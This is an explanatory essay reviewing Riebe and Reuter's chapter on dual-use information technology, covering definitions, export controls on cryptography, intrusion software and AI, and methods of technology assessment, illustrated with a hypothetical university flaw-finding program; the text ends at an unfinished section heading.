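# Thea Riebe and Christian Reuter on dual use, cybersecurity and peace

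## The chapter and its definitions of dual use

Knowledge, technology or goods are dual use if they can serve both civilian and military ends, or both beneficial and harmful ones. The standard example comes from nuclear physics, where enriching uranium yields both fuel for power stations and material for bombs. Biologists have argued over the problem since the 1970s, when advances in biotechnology raised fears of new biological weapons. Computer scientists took it up later and less systematically, although both civilian offices and military headquarters use their products. The computer science student council at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt), in Germany, noticed the problem early, and its mascot since 1986 has been a baby holding an assault rifle.

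Riebe and Reuter (2019) wrote a textbook chapter, *Dual Use and Dilemmas for Cybersecurity, Peace and Technology Assessment*, on how to recognise research that others could use for harmful or military purposes, which rules govern it, and how researchers can assess their own projects.

### The authors, the book and the later versions

Christian Reuter trained in information systems and holds what the book's foreword calls Germany's first professorship in information technology (IT) for peace and security. Thea Riebe came from peace and conflict studies and wrote the chapter while working on a doctorate in Reuter's research group, Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC). The group now lists her as a postdoctoral researcher. In the foreword to her published dissertation (Riebe, 2023), her supervisor wrote that there was still too little research on dual use in computer science.

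*Information Technology for Peace and Security*, edited by Reuter (2019), has 19 chapters by 27 authors. Springer Vieweg released the e-book on 12 March 2019 and the 424-page printed book two weeks later. Riebe and Reuter's chapter is the eighth, on pages 165 to 183. The preface addresses computer scientists, IT security specialists and peace researchers first, then engineers, natural scientists and readers from the humanities and social sciences. That mixed audience may explain why the chapter defines both anarchy in international relations and cryptography. The chapter aims to teach students how the meaning of dual use varies between technologies, how to reflect on methods of technology assessment, and how to apply TU Darmstadt's civil clause, the university's commitment to research for peaceful and civilian purposes. In one of the six exercises, students find out whether their own university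 restricts dual-use research.

The chapter has since appeared in two revised versions. *Dual-Use Information Technology* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2024) updates it for a new edition of the book, with Stefka Schmid, a colleague at PEASEC, as an additional author. It drops the separate section on the cybersecurity dilemma, which concerns how one state's efforts to protect itself can alarm others, but keeps a paragraph on the subject in the introduction. It adds artificial intelligence (AI) as a case for regulation and discusses design methods that build ethical values into software. The same three authors adapted the text again as *Creative Uses of IT* for the *Conflict & Health Handbook*, which De Gruyter published in 2026. This version takes a European perspective and opens with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the pressure it put on civil clauses. Its account of German policy stops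 in 2024, two years before publication.

### Why one definition will not do

Riebe and Reuter use the phrase "dual-use dilemma" in a weaker and a stronger sense. In their introduction, it means only that items, knowledge and technology can have both beneficial and harmful applications, which does not by itself create a dilemma. Later they describe an actual dilemma, in which a society cannot simply ban a technology for its harmful uses because its beneficial uses are too valuable. States faced this dilemma with nuclear energy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they kept the technology available for peaceful purposes and had the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that nobody diverted it.

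That kind of inspection depends on plants being large and owners few. Riebe and Reuter observe that nuclear technology is less accessible than biotechnology, which is less accessible than IT. States hold a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, so the natural question about a reactor is whether its owner will use it for civilian or military ends. A terrorist group could obtain a biological laboratory, and a laboratory accident can cause a disaster, so life scientists ask about harm, whoever causes it. Software is available to anyone with a laptop. In *Concluding Observations*, the closing essay of a 2016 American volume on governing dual-use technologies, Harris puts the three fields in the same order, with nuclear technology the easiest to govern and cyber technology the hardest.

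Riebe and Reuter conclude that no single definition of dual use covers every technology and scenario. They call dual use an "artificial concept" that depends on history, international relations and the features of the technology in question. They also set aside a looser sense, common among engineers, in which a program is dual-use because people use it both at home and at work.

The conclusion seems right, but the ranking by accessibility is less useful for IT than for the other two fields. It identifies who might misuse a technology, and anyone might misuse software. States have built cyber forces, NATO declared cyberspace a military domain in 2016, and criminals use similar tools. A definition designed for either states or terrorists would therefore cover only half of the problem. A computer scientist has to apply several tests to a project, and the chapter provides three.

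### Three tests

Export authorities ask whether an item has both civilian and military uses. Riebe and Reuter quote the US Office of Export Control Cooperation, which gives special materials, sensors, lasers and high-end electronics as examples. The European Commission expressly includes software, and adds anything that can contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The test suits officials who must decide about a shipment without waiting for a theory of harm. It also covers equipment that is important to an army but never becomes part of a weapon, such as a system for planning supplies. However, it misses harmful civilian uses, such as using a program for blackmail. It also doesn't separate good military uses from bad ones, so software that routes field ambulances counts just as much as software that aims artillery. Taken literally, the test covers nearly everything an army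 buys, which is why the authorities work from lists of named goods.

Research bodies ask instead whether work can bring both benefit and harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines dual-use research of concern (DURC) as life-science research intended for benefit that "might easily be misapplied to do harm". The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, uses a looser definition, which covers research that can have harmful as well as beneficial effects. Both definitions cover harm done by blackmailers, terrorists and careless laboratories, but not harmless military applications. Although the chapter places them side by side, the WHO's is much narrower, because "easily" sets a threshold, if a vague one, whereas almost any research worth funding can have some harmful effect. The third entry in the chapter's table of definitions, TU Darmstadt's civil clause,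 is a promise about what the university's research is for rather than a definition of dual use.

The narrowest test comes from John Forge, a philosopher of science at Sydney University. In *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, Forge (2010) counts knowledge, technologies and artefacts as dual-use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone can use them to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone can use them in an improvised weapon, as a bomb-maker might use fertiliser. Weapons development must not be the item's intended or primary purpose, so a missile does not count as dual-use. Forge calls the definition provisional. He includes the thresholds because he thinks a classification should rest on people's actual capacities and willingness to misuse an item, rather than on the mere possibility of misuse. The same item can therefore be dual-use in one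 decade or country and not in another.

Riebe and Reuter explain that a weapon is usually a system of components (the part that destroys, the vehicle that delivers it, the launcher, the carrier), and that regulators mostly control particular components. IT can be one of those components or can itself serve as the weapon. Yet the test has clear gaps, which Riebe and colleagues spelled out only in the later version. They point out that it excludes technology that causes harm without being a weapon, and that it does not distinguish civilian from military settings, since people improvise weapons in both. Software that helps a government trace its critics, for example, would fall outside the test. The test is also difficult to apply to computer science because it requires an agreed idea of what a weapon is, and states have no common definition of a cyber weapon.

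Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis, of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, keep the tests separate rather than collecting them. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), they apply the idea of dual use to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, and especially to large language models, which produce text. They treat the civil-military question and the question of high risk against high benefit as two different dilemmas that share a name. For the civil-military question, they quote the US export regulations, which include terrorism among the relevant uses and so cover more than the export office's short formula. They pursue the question of risk and benefit because, in their view, much has been written about military AI and little about generative AI as research of concern.

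Grinbaum and Adomaitis also see a danger in making the benefit-and-harm test too wide. A kitchen knife is indispensable at home and is used in at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold its manufacturer responsible. They therefore suggest the stricter criterion of a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. The example shows that the broad definition is of little use for assigning blame, but classification is a slightly different matter, because an object can be dual-use without its maker being at fault. Still, scale is the most concrete threshold in this literature. Grinbaum and Adomaitis then apply it generously, classing powerful generative AI research as a whole as DURC because of risks such as disinformation, fraud and help with writing code for cyberattacks. This brings back some of the breadth that the stricter criterion was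 meant to remove.

### Is software too general to count?

A more radical view is that the concept of dual use does not suit IT. Herbert Lin's *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* (2016) begins with how much depends on computers, including payroll, inventory, food, water, energy, transport and healthcare. Riebe and Reuter report an objection from the same text that IT is not dual-use in the way physics, biology and chemistry are. According to this objection, information and communication are general-purpose and do no direct harm in themselves, so meaningful governance is hard to imagine.

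US law supports part of this. Its definition of weapons of mass destruction covers devices that kill or seriously injure a significant number of people through toxic chemicals, disease organisms or radiation. Cyber weapons fall outside it, even though, as Riebe and Reuter note, sabotage of critical infrastructure could cause many casualties. The statute classifies weapons by the agent that kills, so code that cut the power to a region's hospitals would be excluded however many patients died. The exclusion is therefore little evidence of how harmful software can be.

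The claim about indirect harm is weaker than it looks. In 2012 virologists published work on altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between mammals. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that the dispute that followed led to a research moratorium and temporary restrictions on publication. A journal article can't infect anyone, but biologists treat such information as dual-use because it makes it easier for someone to do harm, as does a description of a security flaw.

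In a short conference paper, *Accessing Dual-Use in IT Development* (2019), Riebe and Reuter acknowledge the harder problem of generality. They grant that software is versatile and that its effects are indirect, unlike those of atomic, biological and chemical weapons. They ask whether computer science could define its own category of "IT Research and Development of Concern", and answer that this would take case studies specific to each technology and context, which were lacking at the time. Grinbaum and Adomaitis draw the opposite conclusion from Lin's premise. They see the generality of language models as a reason for more concern, because it makes the risks less predictable and more pervasive. Both inferences can hold, since generality can make a technology both more worrying and harder to govern.

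In their conclusion, Riebe and Reuter count as dual-use all items with a "sufficient" risk of use in a weapon system or improvised weapon, or with "significant" beneficial and harmful applications. They don't give a number or procedure for applying either word, or an example of something that falls below the threshold. Operating systems and messaging services both have significant beneficial applications and, in the wrong hands, significant harmful ones. If the definition is meant to determine which IT in general is dual-use, it excludes almost nothing, and Lin's objection is right.

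The thresholds work better when applied to one item at a time, by asking how much a program adds to what a willing attacker can already do. A new text editor adds nothing, while a tool that finds hidden flaws may add a great deal. This reading fits Forge's emphasis on actual capacities and willingness, but the 2019 chapter quotes his bracketed thresholds without the explanation behind them, so a student using only the chapter would have to supply it. The later versions are worse, because Riebe and colleagues offer three alternatives joined by "or", one of which is only that a technology is "relevant for civilian and military applications". That alternative has no threshold, and on a plain reading it covers nearly all software.

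### A worked example

In a hypothetical project, a university builds a program that uses a language model to find security flaws in open-source software. A public funder pays 60% of the cost. A company that also sells to armed forces pays the other 40% and may delay publication of the results by six months. The table applies the tests to this program and to an ordinary word processor to show which tests distinguish between them.

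| Test | The flaw-finding program | A word processor |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian or military use | Yes. Volunteers can repair their code with it; armed forces can protect their own systems or look for ways into others' | Yes. Armies write orders on it |
| Benefit or harm | Yes. The same finding helps whoever repairs the flaw and whoever attacks through it | Yes on the German Research Foundation's wording. No on the WHO's, if one extends it beyond the life sciences, since no serious harm becomes easy |
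| Help in making a weapon | Probably, depending on what the program produces and who receives it | No |

The civil-military test cannot separate the two programs, and the benefit-and-harm test does so only in its stricter wording. Forge's test separates them, but leaves it uncertain whether the university's program is dual use. There is a strong case that it is. According to Reinhold's *Counting Cyber Weapons* (2019), a paper from the same research group, most malicious tools are built from knowledge of vulnerabilities, which attackers turn into exploits (code that gets past a system's protection) and combine with a payload that steals data or disrupts the machine. The university's program would supply that knowledge. Much of an attacker's work remains if the program only marks suspicious lines for a human to check. But if it also writes a working exploit to prove that each flaw is real,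 as a careful researcher might want, its purpose is unchanged and the risk of its use in a weapon is clearly higher.

The company's 40% share of the funding does not change the result of the civil-military test or the benefit-and-harm test, because neither depends on who pays for the program. Under Forge's approach, the funding can matter. If the contract lets the company see the findings during the six-month delay, a firm with military customers would know about flaws before the volunteers who maintain the software do. The classification would then depend partly on the firm's capacity and willingness to use those flaws.

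## Choosing rules and controls for dual-use software

### Why states want controls

The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950, gives states a reason to control dual-use technology even when none of them plans an attack. No authority stands above states, so each must protect itself. When one state buys weapons to be safer, its neighbour can see the weapons but not the intention behind them. The neighbour buys weapons too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Both have spent more and are less secure, although each acted in self-defence. Riebe and Reuter argue that dual-use technology worsens this dilemma by making each side less certain about the other, which raises the risk of a war that nobody intended.

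Riebe and Reuter put "Cybersecurity Dilemma" in a section heading but explain little of what is different in cyberspace, beyond remarking that states monitor one another with intelligence and surveillance technology. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016), which they cite, explains the difference. A state that wants to defend its networks has good reason to find out what its rivals' hackers are preparing, and the best place to look is inside the rivals' own systems. A rival that discovers the intruder can't easily tell whether it came to watch or to prepare an attack, since the same access allows both, so it is safer to assume an attack is being prepared. Work that a state does without entering a rival's systems is ambiguous too. As *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace*, the preceding chapter of the same textbook, points out, studying attack scenarios and looking for weak points improves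 both a state's defences and its ability to attack, and no technical test separates the two.

Riebe and Reuter move from this dilemma to trade rules, but the two are less closely connected than they make it seem. An export licence may keep a tool out of a third country, but it does nothing to reassure a rival about the exporting state's own cyber forces, which need no licence. Measures that let states explain themselves fit the dilemma better, and *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace* lists several, including joint exercises, talks about military doctrine, emergency contacts between governments and a promise not to use cyber weapons first. Export controls are instead meant to keep tools away from buyers who would misuse them.

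### Why the nuclear model transfers poorly

Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are part of a bargain in which the recognised nuclear powers also commit to disarm. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't count the copies of a program, which anyone can email across a border. They also can't tell from the code what its owner wants it for. *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace* cites a 2011 study for the OECD by Sommer and Brown, who placed malicious software on a scale from defacing websites to attacks with lasting destructive effects. They had to judge each case separately, weighing the technical details together with the political situation and the presumed intention of the state behind the program.

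States also have more to lose from inspections of cyber weapons than from inspections of nuclear facilities. Inspecting a reactor does not impair it, but a state that showed inspectors a secret security flaw would risk losing the use of it, because the software's maker could fix it. A cyber treaty modelled on the nuclear one would therefore require states to give up much of the value of their arsenals just to prove what they contain.

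### A menu of measures

Riebe and Reuter offer a range of measures instead of a single treaty. They take the aims from Elisa Harris: to limit or prevent the development of technologies that could serve hostile purposes, to control access to materials, equipment and information, and to promote safe handling. They take the measures themselves from Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons who edited a 2012 volume on managing dual-use risks. These range from binding law to soft law (rules without legal force) to informal measures such as teaching researchers about risks. Tucker recommends combining all three kinds and says governments should adjust the combination as they learn more about the technology.

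Different controls suit different stages of a research project. In basic research, nobody yet knows how the results will be used, so a licensing officer would have nothing to assess. Education suits this stage because it costs little and leaves researchers free to change direction, though it depends on their goodwill. Once a project has a recognisable application, guidelines can set out what its developers should test and document, and a public body can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Journals can intervene when researchers want to publish. In a survey by Oltmann (2015), which Riebe and Reuter cite, 11% of senior editors in engineering and technology said they had had to consider dual-use questions. Binding export law suits finished products, because officials can describe the item, identify the seller and punish a breach.

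Software development doesn't follow this order. Riebe and Reuter concede that research and development is not always linear, and a doctoral student's prototype may be a working tool that reaches users worldwide the day the student uploads it. What leaves the laboratory and who receives it are a better guide to choosing controls than the stage of the project. Awareness of dual-use risks is enough for an idea discussed in a seminar, but a program that breaks into telephones should require a licence, even if a first-year student wrote it.

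### Cryptography: the first software under control

Cryptography scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. After the Second World War its users were mostly military, and the United States controlled its export under the rules for the arms trade. The State Department decided on each licence separately and was so strict that critics said it violated free speech. The government then moved licensing to the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use goods.

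Riebe and Reuter describe an export rule based on key length. In symmetric systems, sender and receiver share one key; in asymmetric systems, a public key encrypts the message and a private key decrypts it. Exporters need no licence for symmetric systems with keys below 56 bits or asymmetric systems with keys below 512 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker has to try. A 56-bit key allows 2⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 72 quadrillion, which specialised machines could search by the late 1990s. In effect, the threshold exempted encryption that a well-equipped agency could break. A 128-bit key allows 2⁷² times as many possibilities. Asymmetric systems need longer keys because an attacker can exploit the mathematical relation between the two keys instead of guessing.

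Current browsers and messaging services use far stronger keys than that. They remain easy to export because products that are in general use and available to the public are exempt. Travellers may also take an encryption system abroad for personal use.

The US government also promoted key escrow, under which a third party keeps a copy of the key so that the authorities can decrypt messages. Developers and civil rights activists protested, and some deliberately undermined the export rules. This conflict became known as the crypto wars. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) traces how the controls were relaxed. In 2000 the EU abolished export controls on cryptography between its members, and the Clinton administration then relaxed its own rules for the EU and several other countries. By that time companies needed encryption for ordinary business, and the Cold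 War reason for withholding it no longer applied.

Riebe's dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), complicates the view that this was a victory for the protesters. It examines US cryptography policy since 1990 alongside the intelligence agencies' mass-surveillance programmes. Private companies are central to both, since they spread encryption to the public and also serve as intermediaries for surveillance. Riebe and colleagues add that social media platforms and messaging services did more than anyone to distribute end-to-end encryption, which only the people in a conversation can undo, but also became important tools of mass surveillance. Edward Snowden's disclosures of 2013 had already shown how closely IT companies and security agencies cooperated. A rule about key length does not address surveillance through companies, because an agency that can get data from the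 company does not need to break the cipher.

### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar lists

The main international rules for dual-use exports come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States but not China. Members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control and apply them through their own laws. No member can veto another's sale. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* points out that an export control requires the seller to get a licence and does not ban the sale.

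Controls on intrusion software were added to the lists after reports that repressive governments were using Western surveillance technology. The Wassenaar definition covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or modify data, or change the way a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. The controls apply to the equipment and software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge for developing it, but not to the code that ends up on the victim's phone.

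The 2019 chapter dates these amendments to 2013 and 2015 on one page and to 2013 and 2016 on the next. The Wassenaar Arrangement's records support the second pair. Its *Summary of Changes* (2013) shows three new entries for intrusion software and a new definition. The *Summary of Changes* for 2015 records no amendment to those entries, but it does record a complete rewrite of the category that covers cryptography, which may explain the 2015 date. The 2016 plenary changed the opening words of two of the entries, according to the *Summary of Changes* of February 2017. Riebe and Reuter leave out the amendment that matters most to researchers. The *Summary of Changes* of December 2017 shows new notes to the entry on technical knowledge that exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response".

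Security researchers had fought for those exemptions. They test security by trying to break it, with tools much like those criminals use. Ruohonen and Kimppa think the definition could cover automatic vulnerability scanners and even common tools for finding programming errors. The definition is also too narrow, since many attacks, especially on websites, need no outside instructions. Just Security raised the more basic question of when a line of code is "specially designed" to install intrusion software rather than software of any kind.

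The dispute began in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed to apply the controls to penetration testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. In penetration testing, a company pays specialists to attack its own systems. Google called the rules dangerously broad, the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on behalf of researchers, and security companies formed a coalition against them. The department withdrew the proposal within about two months, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Civil society was less united than in the crypto wars, because human rights groups had pressed for the controls.

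The lists also exempt debuggers and other tools for analysing programs, software that manages digital copyright, and software for tracking lost devices. The controls do not cover programs in the public domain, which for this purpose include openly published code. The exemptions answer the most serious of the researchers' objections, but they leave a good deal to interpretation. In *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, a guide for governments, Bromley and Brockmann (2026) report that companies and researchers still find the scope of the entries unclear, and recommend more detailed official guidance rather than narrower controls. That seems sensible, since wording that exempted every testing tool would probably exempt some spyware too.

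The later versions of the chapter add a case in which the law failed. Riebe and colleagues, citing the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, report that the Turkish government used the German spyware FinFisher in 2016 and 2017, although Germany had not approved its export. They present the case as an example of a loophole for surveillance sold as a service. But they also say that the EU had required individual licences for such software since 2015, so weak enforcement seems the more likely explanation. Turkey was also a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so membership is a poor guide to how a government will use a tool.

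Services are still a gap in export controls. A spyware company can keep its program on its own server and let a foreign customer operate it from abroad. Bromley and Brockmann found that states disagree about who the exporter is then, which step requires a licence, and whether using software without downloading it counts as an export.

### What EU law adds

Riebe and Reuter report two complaints about the Wassenaar Arrangement, that it isn't a binding treaty and that software doesn't pass through customs. EU law addresses the first by making the Wassenaar entries directly applicable law in every member state. The chapter quotes Regulation No 428/2009, which did this until Regulation 2021/821 replaced it. The European Commission updates the current regulation's annex, for instance with its *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025). The second complaint still applies because, although the rules cover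 transfers by email and through cloud servers, the authorities mostly have to rely on exporters to come forward.

EU law also goes further than Wassenaar on human rights. When the buyer is an army, a police force or a similar body, member states must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that it might use the item for internal repression or other serious abuses. Wassenaar recommends a comparable check for conventional weapons but not for dual-use goods.

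Article 5 of the regulation is a catch-all clause for surveillance tools that are not on the list. It applies if a tool was specially designed for covert surveillance of people and the buyer may intend to use it for repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. In theory, this solves the problem of lists lagging behind technology, but Bromley and Brockmann know of no case in which a member state has used the clause or a company has reported a sale under it. They suspect that its wording is partly to blame. The British equivalent depends mainly on who the recipient is, for example a security service in a country under embargo, and an official told them that it had been applied to exports of surveillance technology. This is probably the better design for software, because officials can identify a recipient more easily than they can infer a purpose from code.

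### Artificial intelligence

The later versions of the chapter add AI as a third case. Riebe and colleagues explain that its potential for harm has drawn more attention from legislators, such as the EU, and from ethics committees. They note in the 2026 version that Wassenaar does not yet cover AI. It does cover fast computers, and between 2013 and 2017 its members raised the performance threshold for these from 3 to 29 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculations per second, to keep pace with the market. A numerical threshold for AI could become outdated in the same way. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions revised entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes but does not mention AI.

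The EU began with soft law, issuing guidelines in 2019 for lawful, ethical and robust AI that carry no penalties. Both later versions of the chapter describe the AI Act as a 2023 legal proposal, which is out of date. The Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models followed that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

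For dual use, the Act's exclusions matter more than its fines. The Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems developed solely for scientific research. It still covers products with both civilian and military customers. Riebe and colleagues expect the Act to influence companies worldwide because those companies want European customers. They may well be right about civilian products, but the Act gives the EU no such leverage over purely military ones.

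They do not discuss the limits that AI companies set for themselves, but two cases from 2026 can be compared with Harris's aims. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Here a company, rather than a state, controlled access. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the ability itself by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot could not have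 relied on access control, because it later published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic's approach looks stronger for as long as a company maintains it, but both approaches are voluntary and neither binds competitors.

### Export rules for the flaw-finding program

Export law may never apply to the university's program, which uses a language model to find flaws in open-source software, because most dual-use items move freely within the EU. Export law could become relevant if the company that pays 40% of the costs has its laboratory outside the EU, or if a colleague overseas asks for a copy.

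If the program only marks suspicious lines of code, the entries for intrusion software probably don't cover it, because it doesn't bypass any defences. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says the EU's catch-all clause might cover vulnerability scanners. Under the wording of Article 5, it seems unlikely to cover the university's program, since the university did not design it for the covert surveillance of people.

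The answer changes if the program also writes working exploits. An exploit that defeats a protective countermeasure and makes a device run instructions supplied from outside meets the definition of intrusion software, and the university's program would generate such exploits. The university could argue that it "specially designed" the program to find flaws, and that the exploits only confirm them. An authority might accept this, but the university should ask before it sends anything abroad.

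Its findings need separate treatment. Reporting a flaw to the volunteers who maintain the software is vulnerability disclosure, which the 2017 notes exempt. Sending the same report to a sponsor that sells to armed forces and cannot repair the flaw is much harder to describe as vulnerability disclosure.

While the code is confidential during the six-month delay before publication, passing it to a company outside the EU could require a licence. Once the university makes it public, the public-domain exemption applies and the export controls no longer do, but far more people could then misuse the program.

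## Assessing the risks of a project while it is under way

A licensing officer sees a program only when someone wants to send it abroad, and by then its developers have settled most of what it can do. Riebe and Reuter therefore want researchers to start assessing their own projects early. Their reason is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. The makers of a young technology can change it easily but can't foresee its effects, and by the time those effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive.

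Software fits the dilemma, except that developers can rewrite a finished program far more easily than engineers can rebuild a reactor. Once the program is released, though, nobody can recall the copies. A team that deletes a dangerous function the day before release prevents a good deal of harm, but if it waits until the day after, everyone who has already downloaded the program still has the function. An assessment late in development can therefore still be useful, provided it comes before the release.

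Riebe and Reuter divide responsibility for assessing risks among several institutions, in a process repeated as the project develops. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026), an article in *Research Ethics*, reports that scholars agree that every party has duties. That agreement doesn't settle who has to act. Ethics committees are the obvious candidates, but they mostly protect the people and animals in experiments, so a program tested without human subjects may never come before them, however dangerous its later uses.

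### Does the pessimistic scenario settle the matter?

The precautionary principle calls for protective measures against serious harm even before scientists have established cause and effect. Riebe and Reuter apply it to dual use with the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that the pessimistic scenario should guide a decision, rather than the optimistic one. In the 2024 version of the chapter, Riebe and colleagues also justify the rule, arguing that technology extends the effects of human action so far in space and time that people must consider future generations and the biosphere.

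Jonas's rule is a useful corrective for developers, who know what they built a program for and may underrate what others could do with it. But they can't use it to decide when to continue, because every dual-use project has a harmful scenario by definition, and the rule, taken literally, would stop every project. It also fails when both choices could end badly, because it counts against both. In the worked example, if the university finishes its flaw-finding program, criminals may use it, but if the university abandons the program, the flaws stay in the code and criminals may find them with their own tools. The rule works best where one course risks irreversible harm and the other only delays a benefit, which is closer to the environmental cases that Riebe and Reuter mention than to most software.

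A researcher also needs to consider whether another approach could bring similar benefits at less risk, as *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, an article on Latin America, recommends. The university's team could, for example, confirm a flaw by making the faulty program crash, without writing code that takes control of it.

The most practical help with deciding how to respond to a risk comes from robotics. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) use a standard method from risk management. The assessor rates both the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3, multiplies the two numbers, and weighs the result against the expected benefits. The assessor can then accept the risk, avoid it by pausing or not publishing the work, reduce it, or transfer it by alerting colleagues or a government.

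If the university's program only marks suspicious lines, one might rate it 2 for likelihood and 2 for severity. The product, 4, is a medium risk that calls for some safeguards. If the program also writes working exploits, both ratings could rise to 3, and a product of 9 calls for drastic changes or for stopping the project. These ratings are guesses, and the scale is inconsistent. Righetti and Boulanin's grid labels a score of 3 as medium, but the key below it lists 3 as low and puts 6 in two categories. They also stress that such judgements are partly subjective and that people with different interests should take part. Still, their method allows for either continuing or stopping the work, while Jonas's rule only allows for stopping it.

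The EU applies precaution in its research programmes through responsible research and innovation (RRI). In RRI, researchers and other members of society respond to each other's concerns in an open process and consider whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Riebe and Reuter present RRI as a way of implementing precaution, but the test of desirability goes further, since a harmless product that nobody needs would fail it. Openness is also difficult in security research because a team can't discuss an unrepaired flaw in public without informing attackers, although it can discuss the tool's purpose, sponsors and release plan.

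### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's effects on society, made to advise policy makers and inform the public. Riebe and Reuter also give a democratic reason for it: if only a few experts understand complex technologies, those experts may end up ruling. They list four forms:

- In participatory assessment, social and political groups discuss a technology's undesired effects.
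- In parliamentary assessment, specialists advise members of parliament on particular technologies.
- In expert assessment, specialists give mostly written opinions.
- In prospective technology assessment (ProTA), researchers examine a technology while they are developing it, so that they can limit its negative effects.

These forms overlap, since a prospective assessment can include citizens as well as experts. Parliamentary assessment depends on politicians' willingness to pay for it. The US Congress had its own assessment office from 1972 until funding cuts closed it in 1995. The German parliament's office opened in 1990, though all three versions of the chapter date it to 1973, the year of an early proposal.

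Philippi (2026), a political theorist at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, argues that technology assessment can bring the necessary ambivalence to the public debate about civil-military cooperation. But a doctoral student who has to decide what to program next needs ProTA, an approach with three dimensions that Liebert and Schmidt set out in 2010.

The assessor starts before the technology is fully developed. The work involves listing plausible uses and identifying the decisions that will be hard to reverse. For the flaw-finding program, the main such decision is whether it should write exploits.

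The second dimension concerns knowledge and intentions. The assessor compares what the participants want with the consequences the technology could realistically have, and the participants adjust their goals accordingly. At the university, the assessor asks the researchers, the public funder and the company separately what they hope to get from the program. The team can also run a prototype on flaws that maintainers have already repaired, to see how much it adds to existing tools.

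The third dimension is the power to shape the technology. The assessor finds out who can still change the project and brings them into the discussion. The researchers control the code, while the company has influence because it provides 40% of the funding and has the right to delay publication. The volunteers who maintain the software depend most on prompt warnings, but they have no say unless the team invites them.

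ProTA aims to shape technology rather than control it, which partly answers the worry about Jonas's rule. It replaces the question of whether to proceed with several smaller questions about how to proceed, many of which have good answers. But this approach relies on persuasion, and a sponsor could listen to every concern and still insist on the original plan. Some projects also have no harmless form, such as a tool whose only purpose is to enter other people's phones unnoticed. ProTA therefore needs a point at which the team is prepared to stop, and Riebe and Reuter don't say where that point is.

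### From assessment to design

The 2024 version gives more attention to what developers can do with the findings. It recommends value sensitive design, in which designers build into a system the values of the people it affects. They identify these values empirically, often through research with users, and look for conflicts between them before choosing a design.

In the worked example, the maintainers would want a quick private warning, the company might want a head start, and the researchers would want to publish. A six-month delay benefits the company but leaves users of the faulty software at risk. The team could reduce the conflict by reporting flaws to the maintainers immediately and delaying only the paper. Interviews can reveal such conflicts but not resolve them. The method calls for including "legitimate" values, so someone still has to judge whether a sponsor's wish for exclusive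 knowledge is legitimate.

Developers also work within decisions that others have made. Riebe and colleagues draw on a 2021 study by Gogoll and others, who found that law or business strategy settles most ethical questions. Technical choices, such as which AI model or database to use, can still have large effects. The table sets out the three levels and applies them to the university's program.

| Level | What needs deciding | What developers can do | The flaw-finding program |
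|---|---|---|---|
| Law and society | Whether the technology is desirable, and which risks its benefits justify | Publish their knowledge and inform legislators | Explain to legislators how such tools affect volunteers who maintain software |
| Business | Whether it is profitable, and whether it matters in security-critical settings | Warn managers about harmful uses | Ask the university to renegotiate the company's early access |
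| Development | What the program must do, and how its design can prevent misuse | Test for misuse repeatedly and change the design | Leave out exploit writing, or restrict it to code whose maintainers agree |

Many software teams now use agile development, in which they build and test in short cycles instead of following one long plan. They can look for potential misuse in each cycle. However, Riebe and colleagues point out that constant change makes it difficult to implement requirements that don't describe a specific function, and that such requirements are hard to measure. "The program must be hard to misuse" is one such requirement. A team could make it more concrete by checking, at the end of each cycle, what an attacker can now do with the program that they couldn't do before.

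### CySecAlert

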